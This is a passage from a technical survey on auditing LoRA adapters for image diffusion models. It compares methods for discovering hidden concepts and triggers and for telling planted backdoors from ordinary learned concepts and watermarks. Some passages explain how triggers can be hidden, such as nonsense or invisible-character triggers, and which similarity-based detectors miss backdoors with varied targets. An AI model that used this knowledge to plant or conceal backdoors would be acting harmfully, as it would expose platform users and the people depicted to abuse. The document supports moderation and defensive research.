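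The invented shortlist from earlier has nine portrait prompts and one bridge prompt that the adapter doesn't affect. The bridge prompt's distinctiveness was 0.72. Suppose the nine portrait prompts all produce images of the hidden woman, and these images have a similarity of 0.85 to each other across prompts, 0.45 to the base model's portraits and 0.2 to any bridge. Each portrait prompt's distinctiveness is then 1 − (9 × 0.45 + 0.2)/10 = 0.58, lower than the bridge's. But its agreement score is (8 × 0.85 + 0.2)/9 = 0.78, while the bridge's is 0.20. The final scores are 1.07 for a portrait prompt and 0.56 for the bridge.

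Agreement across prompts can also mislead. If most of the shortlisted prompts contain the word "portrait", their pictures will resemble each other whatever the adapter has learned. Distinctiveness partly corrects for this, because the base model's pictures for those prompts will also be portraits.

The landscape adapter could cause a more serious problem. SCOPE looks for one dominant concept, and Qiu and colleagues warn that an adapter with several comparably strong concepts may need repeated searches. Suppose the uploader trained it on 80 pictures of lakes and 20 of the woman. The lakes might then account for the strongest directions and most of the shortlist, and the agreement score would lower the ranking of the one prompt that shows her. A moderator who uses SCOPE should therefore look through the pictures for every prompt on the shortlist, not only the top-ranked one. This is quick because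 the shortlist has at most 48 prompts.

### How close the discovered prompts come

Qiu and colleagues tested SCOPE on 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They took 48 of them from public platforms and trained the other 116 themselves, on 19 public figures and 10 invented people. To measure success they used the target-concept discrepancy,

Δ = 1 − (1/n) Σ y_i · μ̄,

where the y_i are the unit vectors of ten pictures generated from the discovered prompt. The vector μ̄ is the mean direction of ten reference pictures, which the fine-tuned model generated from the true trigger. SCOPE does not see the references during the search.

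The discrepancy cannot be expected to reach zero, because even the trigger's own pictures vary around their mean. If μ is that mean before rescaling, the average of y · μ̄ is ‖μ‖, and the coherence W equals ‖μ‖². The true trigger would therefore score about 1 − √W, which is 0.078 for a coherence of 0.85.

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues adapted five existing methods from related tasks. The table gives mean discrepancies for Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with readable trigger words, such as the person's name.

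| Method | What the method works from | Real people | Invented people | Anime characters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Adapter weights and both models | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| PEZ | Pictures of the target, no adapter | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| VisDiff | Both models' pictures for generic prompts | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| DriftScope | Both models | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.416 | 0.435 |
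| CompCon | Both models | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.404 | 0.475 |
| DPO-Diff-EPO | Both models | 0.552 | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.509 |

SCOPE's prompts for real people are about as good as the true trigger would be at a coherence of 0.85. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues counted a concept as present if the discrepancy was 0.3 or less, and only SCOPE and PEZ averaged below that. On SDXL, SCOPE scored 0.111 for real people, 0.212 for invented people and 0.173 for anime characters.

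Artistic styles gave higher values, 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL. The increase may be due as much to the styles as to the search, because pictures in one style tend to be less coherent. At a coherence of 0.6, even the true trigger would score about 0.23.

PEZ is the most interesting comparison because it receives pictures of the concept that SCOPE has to discover. It searches for words whose CLIP representation matches those pictures. For the video-game character Chun-Li, its prompt produced anime drawings, but not of her. PEZ doesn't use the adapter, so it can describe what someone looks like but has no way to identify the word the adapter associates with that person. SCOPE can pick up traces of that word in the adapter's weights. For an invented woman whose name in training was "elise rowan", its top prompt contained both "elise" and "rowan". The comparison is therefore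 good evidence that the weights contain useful information about the concept, but it doesn't isolate the quality of SCOPE's search.

Some features of the benchmark probably made the task easier. Qiu and colleagues began every caption with the trigger when training their own adapters, so the repetition that SCOPE depends on was as strong as possible. The adapters in the table also have readable triggers, and SCOPE did less well on meaningless strings of letters and digits. The same CLIP model ranked the shortlist and scored the result, so a wrong face that CLIP scored highly would count as a success. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs independent encoders and human evaluation.

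### Which parts of the search matter

Qiu and colleagues also removed parts of SCOPE one at a time and repeated the discovery on the same group of adapters.

| Version of SCOPE | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.114 |
| Without distinctiveness | 0.119 |
| Without composed words | 0.122 |
| Without the coherence filter | 0.123 |
| Without the whole rendering stage | 0.130 |
| Without agreement across prompts | 0.208 |
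| Without the guided search | 0.393 |

The guided search matters most. Without it, SCOPE drew candidates from the raw vocabulary, and the discrepancy rose to 0.393, slightly worse than VisDiff's. The rendering stage still ran, but it could only choose among the prompts it received, and a random prompt is unlikely to produce an image of one particular person. The higher discrepancy therefore mostly reflects poor candidates and is weak evidence about the scores used to rank them.

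Most of the improvement comes from choosing the right words rather than evolving them into better prompts. When Qiu and colleagues kept the three pools but combined their entries at random, the discrepancy was 0.135. The pools therefore account for 0.258 of the total 0.279 improvement, and evolution for the other 0.021. Combining the entries that scored best individually gave 0.173, worse than the random combinations. An auditor who wants a simpler tool could rank words by alignment, combine the best ones at random and render the resulting prompts.

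The strongest directions are also essential. Replacing them raised the discrepancy to 0.334 with two random directions and to 0.398 with the weakest directions. The number of directions kept matters much less, since keeping one gave a discrepancy of 0.128 and keeping four gave 0.127.

In the table, removing either coherence or distinctiveness raises the discrepancy by less than 0.01. The effect may be this small because SCOPE applied both scores to a short list of prompts already selected using the weights, and many of those prompts probably exposed the concept anyway. Testing how well the scores work by themselves would require a broad set of prompts, including many that the adapter does not affect, and none of these experiments uses one. Qiu and colleagues also give no standard errors, and every version repeats a search that involves chance, so a difference of 0.005 could be noise.

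Comparing two of the rows shows that, on this shortlist, picking the most distinctive prompt was worse than not rendering any images. With no rendering stage, SCOPE presumably returns the prompt with the best alignment, which gives 0.130. With the coherence filter and distinctiveness but no agreement score, it gives 0.208. The gap was largest for anime characters, at 0.138 without rendering and 0.242 with distinctiveness. The bridge example shows how this can happen. An auditor can still use coherence and distinctiveness to check a candidate, but she shouldn't use distinctiveness to choose from a mixed list.

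### Looking for any difference between the models

Several of the methods in the comparison address the broader question of how two models' pictures differ. In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues designed the most elaborate of these, CompCon, to compare separate image generators, but it also works for a fine-tuned model and its base.

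CompCon renders a large set of starting prompts in both models. For each prompt in a sample, it places one model's pictures in a row above the other's and asks a vision-language model what appears more often in the top row. The answers are attributes such as "flames". CLIP then measures the similarity s between each attribute a and the two sets of pictures, I₁ and I₂. A prompt counts as showing the difference if

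s(a, I₁) > t and s(a, I₁) − s(a, I₂) > δ,

with fixed thresholds t and δ. The share of prompts that pass becomes the attribute's score.

In a second stage, CompCon works out which prompts cause the difference. A language model reads prompts that did and did not produce flames and writes a description of those that did. CompCon then collects new prompts that fit the description, generates images from them and counts how many show flames. It repeats this several times and keeps the description that yields the highest share of images with flames. Dunlap and colleagues used this method to find that the generator PixArt adds flames to images for prompts about strong emotions, while SDXL-Lightning doesn't. They also found that PixArt illustrates loneliness with wet streets.

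This would be a good way to find a behaviour that affects a whole category of prompts, because the auditor gets a rule she can read and test. It is less suited to a behaviour tied to one unusual word, because the vision-language model can only identify things that appear in the first set of pictures. If none of the starting prompts produces a picture of the hidden woman, the second stage has no evidence of her to use.

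VisDiff has the same limitation, because it describes in words how two fixed sets of images differ and doesn't look for new prompts. Qiu and colleagues gave it pictures that both models had generated from the same generic prompts and seeds, then used its descriptions as prompts. A description like "a woman with dark hair" would produce some dark-haired woman but probably not the right one, even if the right woman's face was plainly visible in the original pictures. VisDiff's 0.383 may therefore understate what a person would notice. It would still make sense for a moderator to start with a few dozen generic prompts, since some adapters are so heavily trained that their concept appears for almost any prompt.

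*DriftScope* searches more widely. It identifies the words whose associated visual concepts changed most during fine-tuning, and Qiu and colleagues inserted the top words into its prompt templates. They also modified DPO-Diff-EPO, a prompt optimiser, to look for prompts on which the two models' pictures differ. This method searches for differences most directly but has the worst average in the comparison, 0.509. The result doesn't show that searching directly is a bad approach, because the optimiser was built for another purpose and may not have found the prompts with the largest differences.

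There is still good reason to expect such a result. The difference between two models' outputs depends on what the base model would have drawn, while the trained concept depends on what the training pictures had in common, so the difference may not match the concept. Suppose an adapter teaches a model the face of one young woman. The base model already draws young women, so the adapter mainly changes which woman appears. The averages might then be W_A = 0.90, W_B = 0.75 and C = 0.70, which gives a distance D of 0.25.

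If all the training photographs were close-ups, a prompt for a crowded market might, as a side effect, produce a close-up of a single stall. With W_A and W_B both at 0.60 and C at 0.35, D is 0.50. An auditor who ranked prompts by D would put the market first, although nobody trained the adapter on markets. In this invented case, ranking by the gain in coherence would put the right prompt first, because the gain is 0.15 for the woman and 0 for the market. But a side effect can also raise coherence, for example if the adapter draws the same stall every time.

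SCOPE's use of the weights helps here because it provides a different kind of evidence. The market pictures can change a lot without the word "market" aligning with the adapter's strongest input directions. *DriftScope* is still better for finding out what fine-tuning damaged, because the change in the market scenes is what that search is meant to find.

### Describing a concept from its pictures

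An auditor who uses a hosted service cannot search the model's weights. She may still have a prompt whose pictures consistently contain something she did not ask for, and want a description of it. *Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, 2026) proposes a method for this situation called EmbGA, which needs only the prompt, the pictures and a separate CLIP model.

It looks for a short sequence of tokens c that makes the prompt x a better description of the set of pictures I when added to the end:

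maximise (1/|I|) Σ cos(f_text(x, c), f_img(I_k)),

where f_text and f_img are CLIP's text and image encoders and I_k is the k-th picture. If a prompt about a president keeps producing a man with a red tie, adding "red tie" should raise this average.

EmbGA is also an evolutionary search, but it alters tokens in a different way from SCOPE. A token's number in the vocabulary has nothing to do with its meaning, so moving from one number to the next can turn a sensible word into an unrelated one. EmbGA works with each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside CLIP. To combine two parents, it picks a random point between their embeddings at each position:

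o = r · E(p₀) + (1 − r) · E(p₁), with r between 0 and 1.

A mutation moves the result partway towards the embedding of a random word. EmbGA then replaces each vector with the nearest real token and calculates the score. A new sequence competes only with the parent it resembles most, which helps to preserve several different descriptions.

This procedure needs no gradients (derivatives that indicate how to change an input to raise a score). PEZ uses gradients to adjust embeddings, which it converts to real tokens at every step, so it needs deeper access to CLIP than is required to run it forwards.

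Zheng and Fang compared EmbGA with six other optimisers on six hidden concepts, such as a bald president with a red tie or Einstein in a top hat. With a population of 4,000 sequences, EmbGA reached the highest average similarity to the pictures, and one run took 473 seconds. Two methods that use a language model to propose candidates took 15,319 and 26,868 seconds for 100 candidates. When every method had a budget of 100, two gradient-based methods did best.

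A string of odd tokens can score well in CLIP without being a useful description, so Zheng and Fang had a language model grade every token as explicitly related to the concept (1 point), implicitly related (0.5) or unrelated (0). EmbGA with the large budget averaged 0.088, against 0.077 for each of the language-model methods and 0.024 for PEZ. This was the best of the seven results, but it is equivalent to less than one clearly relevant word in a ten-token sequence. In one case, where the pictures showed an elderly person, the search found "grandfather" and "ageing". Zheng and Fang recommend treating the output as a candidate description, not a definite identification.

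The experiment also did not involve a model with a hidden concept. Zheng and Fang produced the pictures with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, from prompts that named the concept. They then gave EmbGA a version of the prompt without the concept. They had 500 pictures for each case, compared with five or ten per prompt in SCOPE.

Because EmbGA does not use a base model, the words it finds may describe anything the pictures share that the prompt leaves out. For the president, they could just as well describe a dark suit or a flag, which an ordinary generator might also add. An auditor with access to the base model could subtract the words' average similarity to the base model's pictures, so that the search favours words that fit only the fine-tuned model's pictures. Zheng and Fang did not test this extension.

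For the landscape adapter, a verbal description such as "a woman with short dark hair" would be of limited use, because the moderator can already see that in the image. To identify the woman, the moderator would have to compare her face with photographs of particular people.

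## Testing for a concept named in advance

A complaint can give the moderator a name to test for before she has a prompt. Suppose an actress writes that somebody has uploaded an adapter of her and attaches ten photographs of herself. The moderator then only has to test whether the model with the landscape adapter encodes more information about the actress's face than the base model does, instead of working out from scratch what the adapter learned.

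### Prompting and classifying

The obvious test is to prompt the adapted model with the actress's name and run a face classifier on the images. This may miss her likeness if a different word triggers it. Yuan and colleagues collected the records of 100,200 adapters on CivitAI and found that most gave no trigger word. Some creators used strings with no ordinary meaning, such as "ohwx" and "sks".

To find out how much this matters, they trained adapters on 50 celebrities and tested several detection methods, along with their own, PAIA, which generates no images. The counts below are inferred from the percentages they report, which are consistent with testing each adapter twice, once for the celebrity it was trained on and once for a celebrity it was not trained on.

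| Method | Celebrities found, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 | Seconds per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions as prompts, then classifier | 3 | 0 | 75 |
| UnlearnDiff prompts, then classifier | 46 | 38 | 2,010 |
| PEZ prompts, then classifier | 38 | 13 | 1,162 |
| PAIA | 47 | 5 | 483 for the first, 54 for each further one |

The classifier was correct on 89.2% of real celebrity photographs, so poor prompts are the main reason the top row has only three successes. An automatic caption such as "a woman in a red dress" doesn't contain the celebrity's name, so the adapter is unlikely to draw her. UnlearnDiff instead uses the classifier to optimise the prompt. It nearly always finds a prompt whose pictures the classifier labels as the celebrity, whether or not the adapter has learned the celebrity. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to classifiers that work well on photographs but badly on generated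 images. Searching until the classifier gives a positive result also tends to turn up images that it misclassifies.

### How PAIA compares the two models

PAIA stands for Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing. Instead of asking the model to draw the actress, it takes her photographs, adds known noise and has both models predict that noise, as they did in training. If the adapter has learned her face, the adapted model should predict the noise in her photographs better than the base model does. For a noisy photograph z_t, PAIA calculates

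e_t = ‖ε_A(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_B(z_t, p) − ε‖²,

where ε is the noise that PAIA added, ε_A and ε_B are the predictions of the adapted model and the base model, and p is a prompt. A negative value means that the adapted model did better. Subtracting the base model's error is important because some photographs, such as those with plain backgrounds, are easy for any model.

The moderator doesn't know the right prompt, so an image-captioning program writes one for each photograph. The caption will be incomplete, but this does little harm once a picture is almost free of noise. In a cross-attention layer, each region of the picture spreads its attention over the prompt's tokens with weights s that add up to 1. How much those weights can shift when the prompt changes depends on the matrix diag(s) − ssᵀ. With two tokens of equal weight, the matrix's entries have magnitude 0.25, but with weights of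 0.99 and 0.01 they shrink to about 0.01. Yuan and colleagues found that attention becomes similarly concentrated as the noise falls, mostly on the marker at the start of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder reads from left to right, so this marker has the same vector whatever words follow it.

The nearly clean pictures are also less informative. A diffusion model forms the overall structure of a picture while it is still mostly noise and adds texture later, and the error differences separated learned from unlearned concepts best at high noise. PAIA therefore runs the adapted model with all its changes only in the cleaner half of the process. In the noisier half, it drops the adapter's changes to the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and keeps the rest, most of which are in the self-attention layers. These layers relate regions of the picture to each other, and SCOPE's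 search does not cover them.

This makes the choice of prompt much less important. Captions worked almost as well as the true training prompts, and even an empty prompt or a few stock phrases such as "best quality" reduced accuracy only slightly.

PAIA then tests whether the differences for the actress are large enough to matter. It first computes the same differences, at several noise levels, for about 100 pictures of things the adapter is not expected to have learned. It fits an isolation forest, a standard program for finding outliers, to these differences. The forest splits the data at random repeatedly, and a point that separates from the others after only a few splits counts as unusual. If the actress's photographs are unusual in this sense, PAIA classifies her as a concept the adapter has learned. The forest needs no examples of a learned concept, which suits a moderator who has only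 ten photographs. But it can also flag photographs on which the adapted model does worse than the base model, so the moderator should check that the differences are negative.

The choice of comparison pictures affects what a positive result means. If the moderator used bridges and flowers, an adapter trained on another woman might make the actress stand out only because she has a woman's face. In their experiments, Yuan and colleagues compared celebrities with other celebrities and cartoon characters with other cartoon characters. For practical use, they suggest rare images that an adapter is unlikely to generate, but portraits of similar people would be safer.

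### PAIA's accuracy and cost

On the celebrity adapters, PAIA's accuracy was 92%, its precision was 90% (the share of its positive results that were correct) and its recall was 94% (the share of learned concepts it found). Yuan and colleagues trained each adapter on half of a celebrity's roughly 20 photographs and audited it with the other half. PAIA therefore worked on photographs the adapter had not been trained on, as the moderator needs it to. For ten cartoon characters, accuracy was also 92%, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 100%.

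When Yuan and colleagues tied the celebrities to unrelated trigger words, PAIA's accuracy rose to 94%. The caption-and-classifier method also improved, from 53% to 75%, although it didn't use the trigger. They therefore think that adapters memorise a concept more strongly when its trigger is abnormal. An odd trigger word gave no protection against PAIA, though it may hide a concept from somebody guessing prompts. PAIA also worked about as well on adapters that contained two or three concepts, apart from a slight drop for those with two celebrities.

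They then tested PAIA on 690 frequently downloaded adapters from CivitAI, using ten images of the true concept and ten unrelated images for each. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for film subjects to 96.9% for cartoon characters. The published percentages imply that PAIA missed 33 true concepts (4.8%) and wrongly accepted 39 false ones (5.7%). Many of these errors involved related concepts, such as characters from the same film or subjects by the same creator.

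The reported speed-up of 18 to 40 times applies when the moderator checks many names against one adapter, because she can reuse the results for the comparison pictures. For a single name, PAIA takes 483 seconds, about a quarter to half the time the prompt optimisers need.

PAIA also requires access to both models' internal predictions, which a hosted service doesn't provide. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the case where an auditor has example images of the suspected subject but can only send queries. Yuan and colleagues designed PAIA for creators who are careless about disclosure, and did not test it on adapters built to evade an audit.

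### One true and one false concept

Qiu and colleagues compared PAIA with SCOPE, their open search. For each adapter, they tested every method on the concept the adapter had learned and on one it had not. They gave PAIA pictures of the concept being tested. SCOPE searched for a carrier prompt without being given either concept, then accepted a concept if the prompt's pictures had a target-concept discrepancy of 0.3 or less.

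| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| PAIA | 0.951 | 0.911 | 1.000 |
| PEZ | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.922 |

These figures are consistent with a group of 51 adapters. PAIA would then have found all 51 true concepts and raised five false alarms, while SCOPE would have missed one concept and raised one false alarm. SCOPE's only advantage is therefore four fewer false alarms. With one false alarm in 51 tests, SCOPE's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

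Testing only one false concept per adapter also gives little information about the mistakes a moderator is most likely to make. If the false concept for an actress's adapter is an anime character, almost any method will reject it. A fair test would include other actresses of the same age and colouring, and other characters from the same film, because Yuan and colleagues found many of PAIA's errors in such cases. SCOPE might have trouble with them too, because two similar-looking women could both fall within a CLIP discrepancy of 0.3.

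The conditions probably favoured SCOPE as well. All the adapters had readable triggers, which suit its search. When Qiu and colleagues used meaningless strings as triggers in otherwise identical adapters, SCOPE's mean discrepancy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.112 to 0.247, close enough to the 0.3 cut-off that some individual adapters probably exceeded it. Qiu and colleagues also had to rebuild PAIA from its published description because no code was available, so their version may differ from the original.

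### Reading a category from the weights

For some material, the moderator must not generate a picture. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) points out that attempting to generate child sexual abuse material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the purpose. This rules out SCOPE's rendering stage. PAIA generates nothing, but it needs pictures of the suspected concept, which would raise the same problem.

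Africa and colleagues, whose survey found metadata inadequate for moderation, propose reading the answer from the adapter's weights. They start from a simplified model of an adapter that has learned one subject:

ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ, so that ΔWx = γ · (aᵀx) · w.

Here a is the cue that activates the adapter, w is the direction the adapter adds to the layer's output, and γ is the strength of the change. SCOPE searches for a because it needs a prompt. Africa and colleagues look for w, which should depend on the subject even if the creator changes the trigger word. In this simplified model, w is the leading left singular vector of ΔW, called u₁. Real weight changes are more complicated, but u₁ is still the strongest output direction. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Africa and colleagues compute u₁ for 16 cross-attention matrices and join the results into a fingerprint of 12,480 numbers. They then train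 a simple classifier on the fingerprints of known adapters to recognise categories of subject.

They could not train this classifier on the harmful material, so they used the age of the people depicted as a harmless substitute. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and randomly varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser. The classifier distinguished the three groups with an average AUROC of 0.993. For one group, the AUROC is the probability that a random adapter from that group scores higher than a random adapter from the others, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same fingerprints did not reveal the randomised training settings.

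A detector for screening uploads also has to avoid giving confident answers about adapters unrelated to age. Africa and colleagues applied theirs to 627 adapters of birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. An even split among the three possible answers would give each a probability of 0.333. The highest of the three probabilities averaged 0.367 and never exceeded 0.7, their threshold for a confident answer.

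The detector also made no confident predictions for 100 adapters of people without age labels. Africa and colleagues take this as evidence that it responds to age rather than to faces in general. But people in photographs have an age, so unless these adapters mixed different ages, the detector may have failed to recognise age outside its own training collection. This is a reasonable worry because, in a separate experiment, a bird detector reached an AUROC of 0.957 when its training data included both available image collections, but only 0.77 or 0.85 when it was tested on birds from a collection absent from its training data.

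Hiding the subject behind a trigger weakened the signal without removing it. In 60 adapters that showed a person of a given age only in response to a rare token, the fingerprint still recovered the age group with an AUROC of 0.83, and 0.96 for children. Rescaling the weights or storing them at lower precision made almost no difference. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade the method but withhold the details.

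None of these tests involved a harmful adapter. An age detector would presumably also flag an adapter a parent made from family photographs, so a positive result can only move an upload up the queue for review. The method also suits categories better than named people, because the classifier needs example adapters to learn from. Its performance on broad subject categories levelled off at about 80 adapters per category, and training that many adapters of one person to investigate a single complaint would be impractical.

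### Naming concepts or searching openly

A platform could keep a list of people and check every upload against it with PAIA. At 54 seconds per name, a list of 1,000 would take about 15 hours for each adapter. If PAIA wrongly accepted 5.7% of the names, as it did with the false concepts on CivitAI, an adapter that contained none of these people would still produce about 57 false matches. The list would also omit most private individuals, such as a woman whose former partner has made an adapter of her, until they complained.

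An open search takes the same time however many people the platform wants to protect. PAIA could check about 36 names in the 40 minutes that SCOPE might need to render its shortlist, though the two times assume different hardware. But if SCOPE returns lakes for the landscape adapter, comparing them with the actress's photographs will wrongly clear the adapter, whereas PAIA tests for her directly.

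The moderator can also combine the two methods by searching for a face and then testing women who resemble it. False matches are most likely among such women, so it would be sensible to run PAIA on photographs of all of them and compare their error differences. If the adapted model improves about equally on photographs of three similar actresses, the test has not identified any of them.

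## Telling a backdoor from an ordinary learned concept

The moderator now has a word that makes the landscape adapter draw a woman. The pictures for that word are alike, and the base model produces nothing similar. An accurately described adapter could give the same measurements. For example, an adapter described as "portraits of my wife, activated by ohwx" would also respond to its word with one recurring face that the base model can't draw.

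Ordinary prompts won't separate the two adapters either. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoored adapter can pass them just as easily as an ordinary one. To tell them apart, the moderator needs evidence that the coherence and overlap scores don't provide.

### Evidence beyond the two signals

A picture that contradicts its prompt can be a sign of a backdoor. An ordinary activation word normally adds its subject to the rest of the prompt, so if "ohwx" stands for a user's wife, "ohwx beside a lake" should show her and a lake. A backdoor often overrides the request, for example by producing a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. A moderator can test for this by adding the suspicious word to prompts that clearly ask for something else and checking how much of each request still appears in the picture. An overtrained ordinary adapter may also produce pictures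 that contradict their prompts, but it will probably do so even without the word.

The moderator can then remove the word, keep the rest of the prompt and the seeds the same, and measure again. If the woman disappears without the word and appears when the moderator adds it to unrelated prompts, the word is causing her to appear. This rules out a general side effect of fine-tuning, but not a legitimate activation word, which would give the same result. The moderator should also check the prompt's character codes, because some triggers are invisible characters or letters that look like ordinary ones.

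The removal test can give a misleading result if the prompt contains words related to the trigger. In Liu and Zhang's example, an adapter with the trigger "fashion" also responds more strongly to "fashionable". If only "fashion" is deleted, "fashionable" might still set off the behaviour, wrongly suggesting that "fashion" had nothing to do with it.

The adapter's description is another kind of evidence. If it names the activation word and the sample pictures show the woman that word produces, nothing is hidden. If the description advertises landscapes and gives a word for them, but a second, undeclared word produces a woman, the case for a backdoor is stronger, though a careless uploader could also have left that word out.

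None of this evidence establishes intent. In the earlier example, a hiker appears by accident in half of the training photographs. If a second person chose the same photographs because the hiker is in them, and used the same captions, settings and random seed, the two adapters would be identical. No measurement of an adapter could then show which person made it.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, showing that planted examples in training data are indistinguishable from natural features unless the investigator knows or assumes something about the structure of the data. For their detector, they assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature. This would be risky for adapters, since the strongest feature of a benign portrait adapter is the person it was made to draw.

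Trigger-like behaviour can also arise without tampering. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patterns that act like backdoor triggers in image classifiers trained on clean data. Classifiers are quite different from image generators, but the finding suggests that trigger-like behaviour alone doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

Evidence of intent has to come from sources outside the model, such as the training captions or the uploader's messages and other uploads. For example, if the captions repeatedly pair the word "cute" and a request for a dog with pictures of cats, the pairing is unlikely to be an accident.

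### Watermarks are planted too

Model owners sometimes plant triggers for a legitimate purpose, to mark a model as theirs. The ownership watermarks mentioned earlier, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark, work like backdoors. The owner checks a suspected copy by sending it prompts that contain the secret trigger. Qi and colleagues set the threshold for this check so that an unwatermarked model would pass only about once in a million tests.

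WatermarkDM meets every observable criterion for a backdoor. Its predefined picture depends on the trigger and is unrelated to the rest of the prompt. The owner also has to leave the trigger out of the description, because a thief who knew it could try to remove the watermark. WatermarkDM differs from a malicious backdoor in the owner's purpose and in what the trigger produces.

An uploader may also unknowingly pass on a watermark. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models with LoRA for 2,000 steps at four different ranks. The SleeperMark test still succeeded 98.8% to 99.6% of the time, whereas WatermarkDM's success rate fell to zero. If the moderator finds a trigger, she should run it through the base model without the adapter. If the base model responds the same way, the adapter's creator didn't add the behaviour.

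Qi and colleagues also looked for triggers in the wording of prompts. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how surprising each word is in context with how surprising it is alone. A formula turns the largest ratio between the two into a suspicion score. Prompts with WatermarkDM's trigger scored 0.964 and prompts with SleeperMark's scored 0.958, even though SleeperMark hardly changes the variety of the pictures. These scores are hard to interpret as probabilities. The published formula cannot give a value below 0.5, yet Qi and colleagues report 0.125 for their own watermark, which uses no trigger.

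Odd wording gives the moderator only weak evidence of a backdoor. A legitimate activation word such as "ohwx" is at least as strange as most triggers, and a backdoor triggered by a common adjective would not look strange.

### Checking whether pictures stay alike

Some detectors estimate whether a particular prompt contains a trigger. *UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, describes one designed for hosted services. It adds unrelated phrases to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and generates a picture for each version. The pictures should differ considerably if the prompt is ordinary, but only slightly if a trigger forces the model to draw one particular thing.

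Up to a constant factor, UFID's score is the output coherence described earlier, but measured across the altered prompts instead of across seeds of one prompt. UFID flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold chosen using a small set of clean examples. Guan and colleagues found that about four altered prompts gave a good balance between accuracy and speed.

The added phrases could also help with harmless adapters. An adapter that has learned the wife's face should still be able to draw her beside a dishwasher, whereas a trigger tied to one fixed picture would keep producing that picture. UFID's published tests don't measure this difference, because they compare triggered inputs with clean ones.

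On text-to-image models, UFID's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 for a trigger that produces a fixed target, but 0.81 to 0.82 for a backdoor made with the same personalisation techniques that teach a model a new subject. Guan and colleagues also argue mathematically that backdoored outputs vary less than clean ones when the input changes slightly. But their proof starts by assuming that clean outputs vary more, which isn't true for some backdoors.

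### Why varied targets weaken the similarity test

Suppose a trigger replaces dogs with cats and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. One prompt gives a cat in the snow, another a cat on a bed, and a third a cat beside a dishwasher. These pictures can vary as much as the dog pictures the user asked for, even though the trigger worked every time.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, measured UFID's similarity score for several backdoors. The table describes each one by what its trigger does.

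| Effect of the trigger | Similarity without trigger | Similarity with trigger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces a fixed picture | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.128 |
| Replaces a dog with a cat, with little variety | 0.799 | 0.931 | 0.132 |
| Replaces a dog with a cat, with normal variety | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.009 |
| Inserts a picture of a tower | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.018 |
| Makes the picture black and white | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.016 |
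| Makes the picture black and white, different backdoor | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.007 |

The increase is large only in the top two rows. In the other rows, it is smaller than the differences between the models' ordinary scores, which range from 0.748 to 0.817. A threshold chosen on one model could therefore fail on another even before anyone adds a trigger.

The loss of accuracy can be severe. In a separate comparison, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested UFID on five backdoors. UFID's AUROC was 0.999 on a backdoor from the same family as the fixed-picture case, but ranged from 0.137 to 0.490 on the other four. Values below 0.5 mean that triggered prompts usually gave *less* similar pictures than clean ones, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

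One of those four backdoors came from a family on which Guan and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.91. In the new comparison, the AUROC for that backdoor was only 0.374. The two tests used captions from different collections, which may explain part of the disagreement. For example, a detailed caption can by itself make clean pictures fairly similar.

An auditor who has the base model can avoid some of this problem by also measuring overlap. As an invented example, suppose the dog-to-cat backdoor leaves both models' coherence at 0.75, but their overlap for the triggered prompt is only 0.65. The gain in coherence is zero, while the distance D is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.20. A low overlap can therefore be informative even when the pictures are varied.

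A user of a hosted service usually has no base model to compare with, but does have the prompt. An extended version of *UFID* (2024) acknowledges that its test hardly separates clean from triggered prompts when the backdoor swaps one object for another and the pictures stay varied. It proposes adding a CLIP score to measure how well the picture matches the prompt.

A single score for the whole picture may not help much. Li, Xu and colleagues tested prompt–picture similarity by itself. The fixed-picture backdoor lowered it from 0.292 to 0.198, but the varied dog-to-cat swap lowered it only from 0.321 to 0.305, because the rest of the scene, such as the bed or the snow, still matched the prompt.

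### Checking the picture against the prompt

BlackMirror, the method that Li, Xu and colleagues propose, compares individual objects instead:

1. A language model lists the objects named in the prompt.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists.
3. The program compares the two lists. Objects in both are "safe", while an object that is missing from the picture or absent from the prompt is suspicious.
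4. It removes safe objects from the prompt at random and generates five new pictures.
5. The vision-language model answers whether each suspicious object is in each new picture, and the program averages its confidence in the answers.

Suppose a triggered prompt asks for a dog on a bed near a window, and the picture shows a cat in the dog's place. BlackMirror classes the bed and window as safe, the dog as missing and the cat as new. It then removes the bed or the window from the prompt and checks whether the cat keeps appearing. It checks separately for inserted patches and unexpected artistic styles.

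The repeated pictures are essential because ordinary generators often add things nobody requested, such as a tree in the background. BlackMirror wrongly flagged an average of 93.06% of clean prompts without the last two steps and 15.09% with them.

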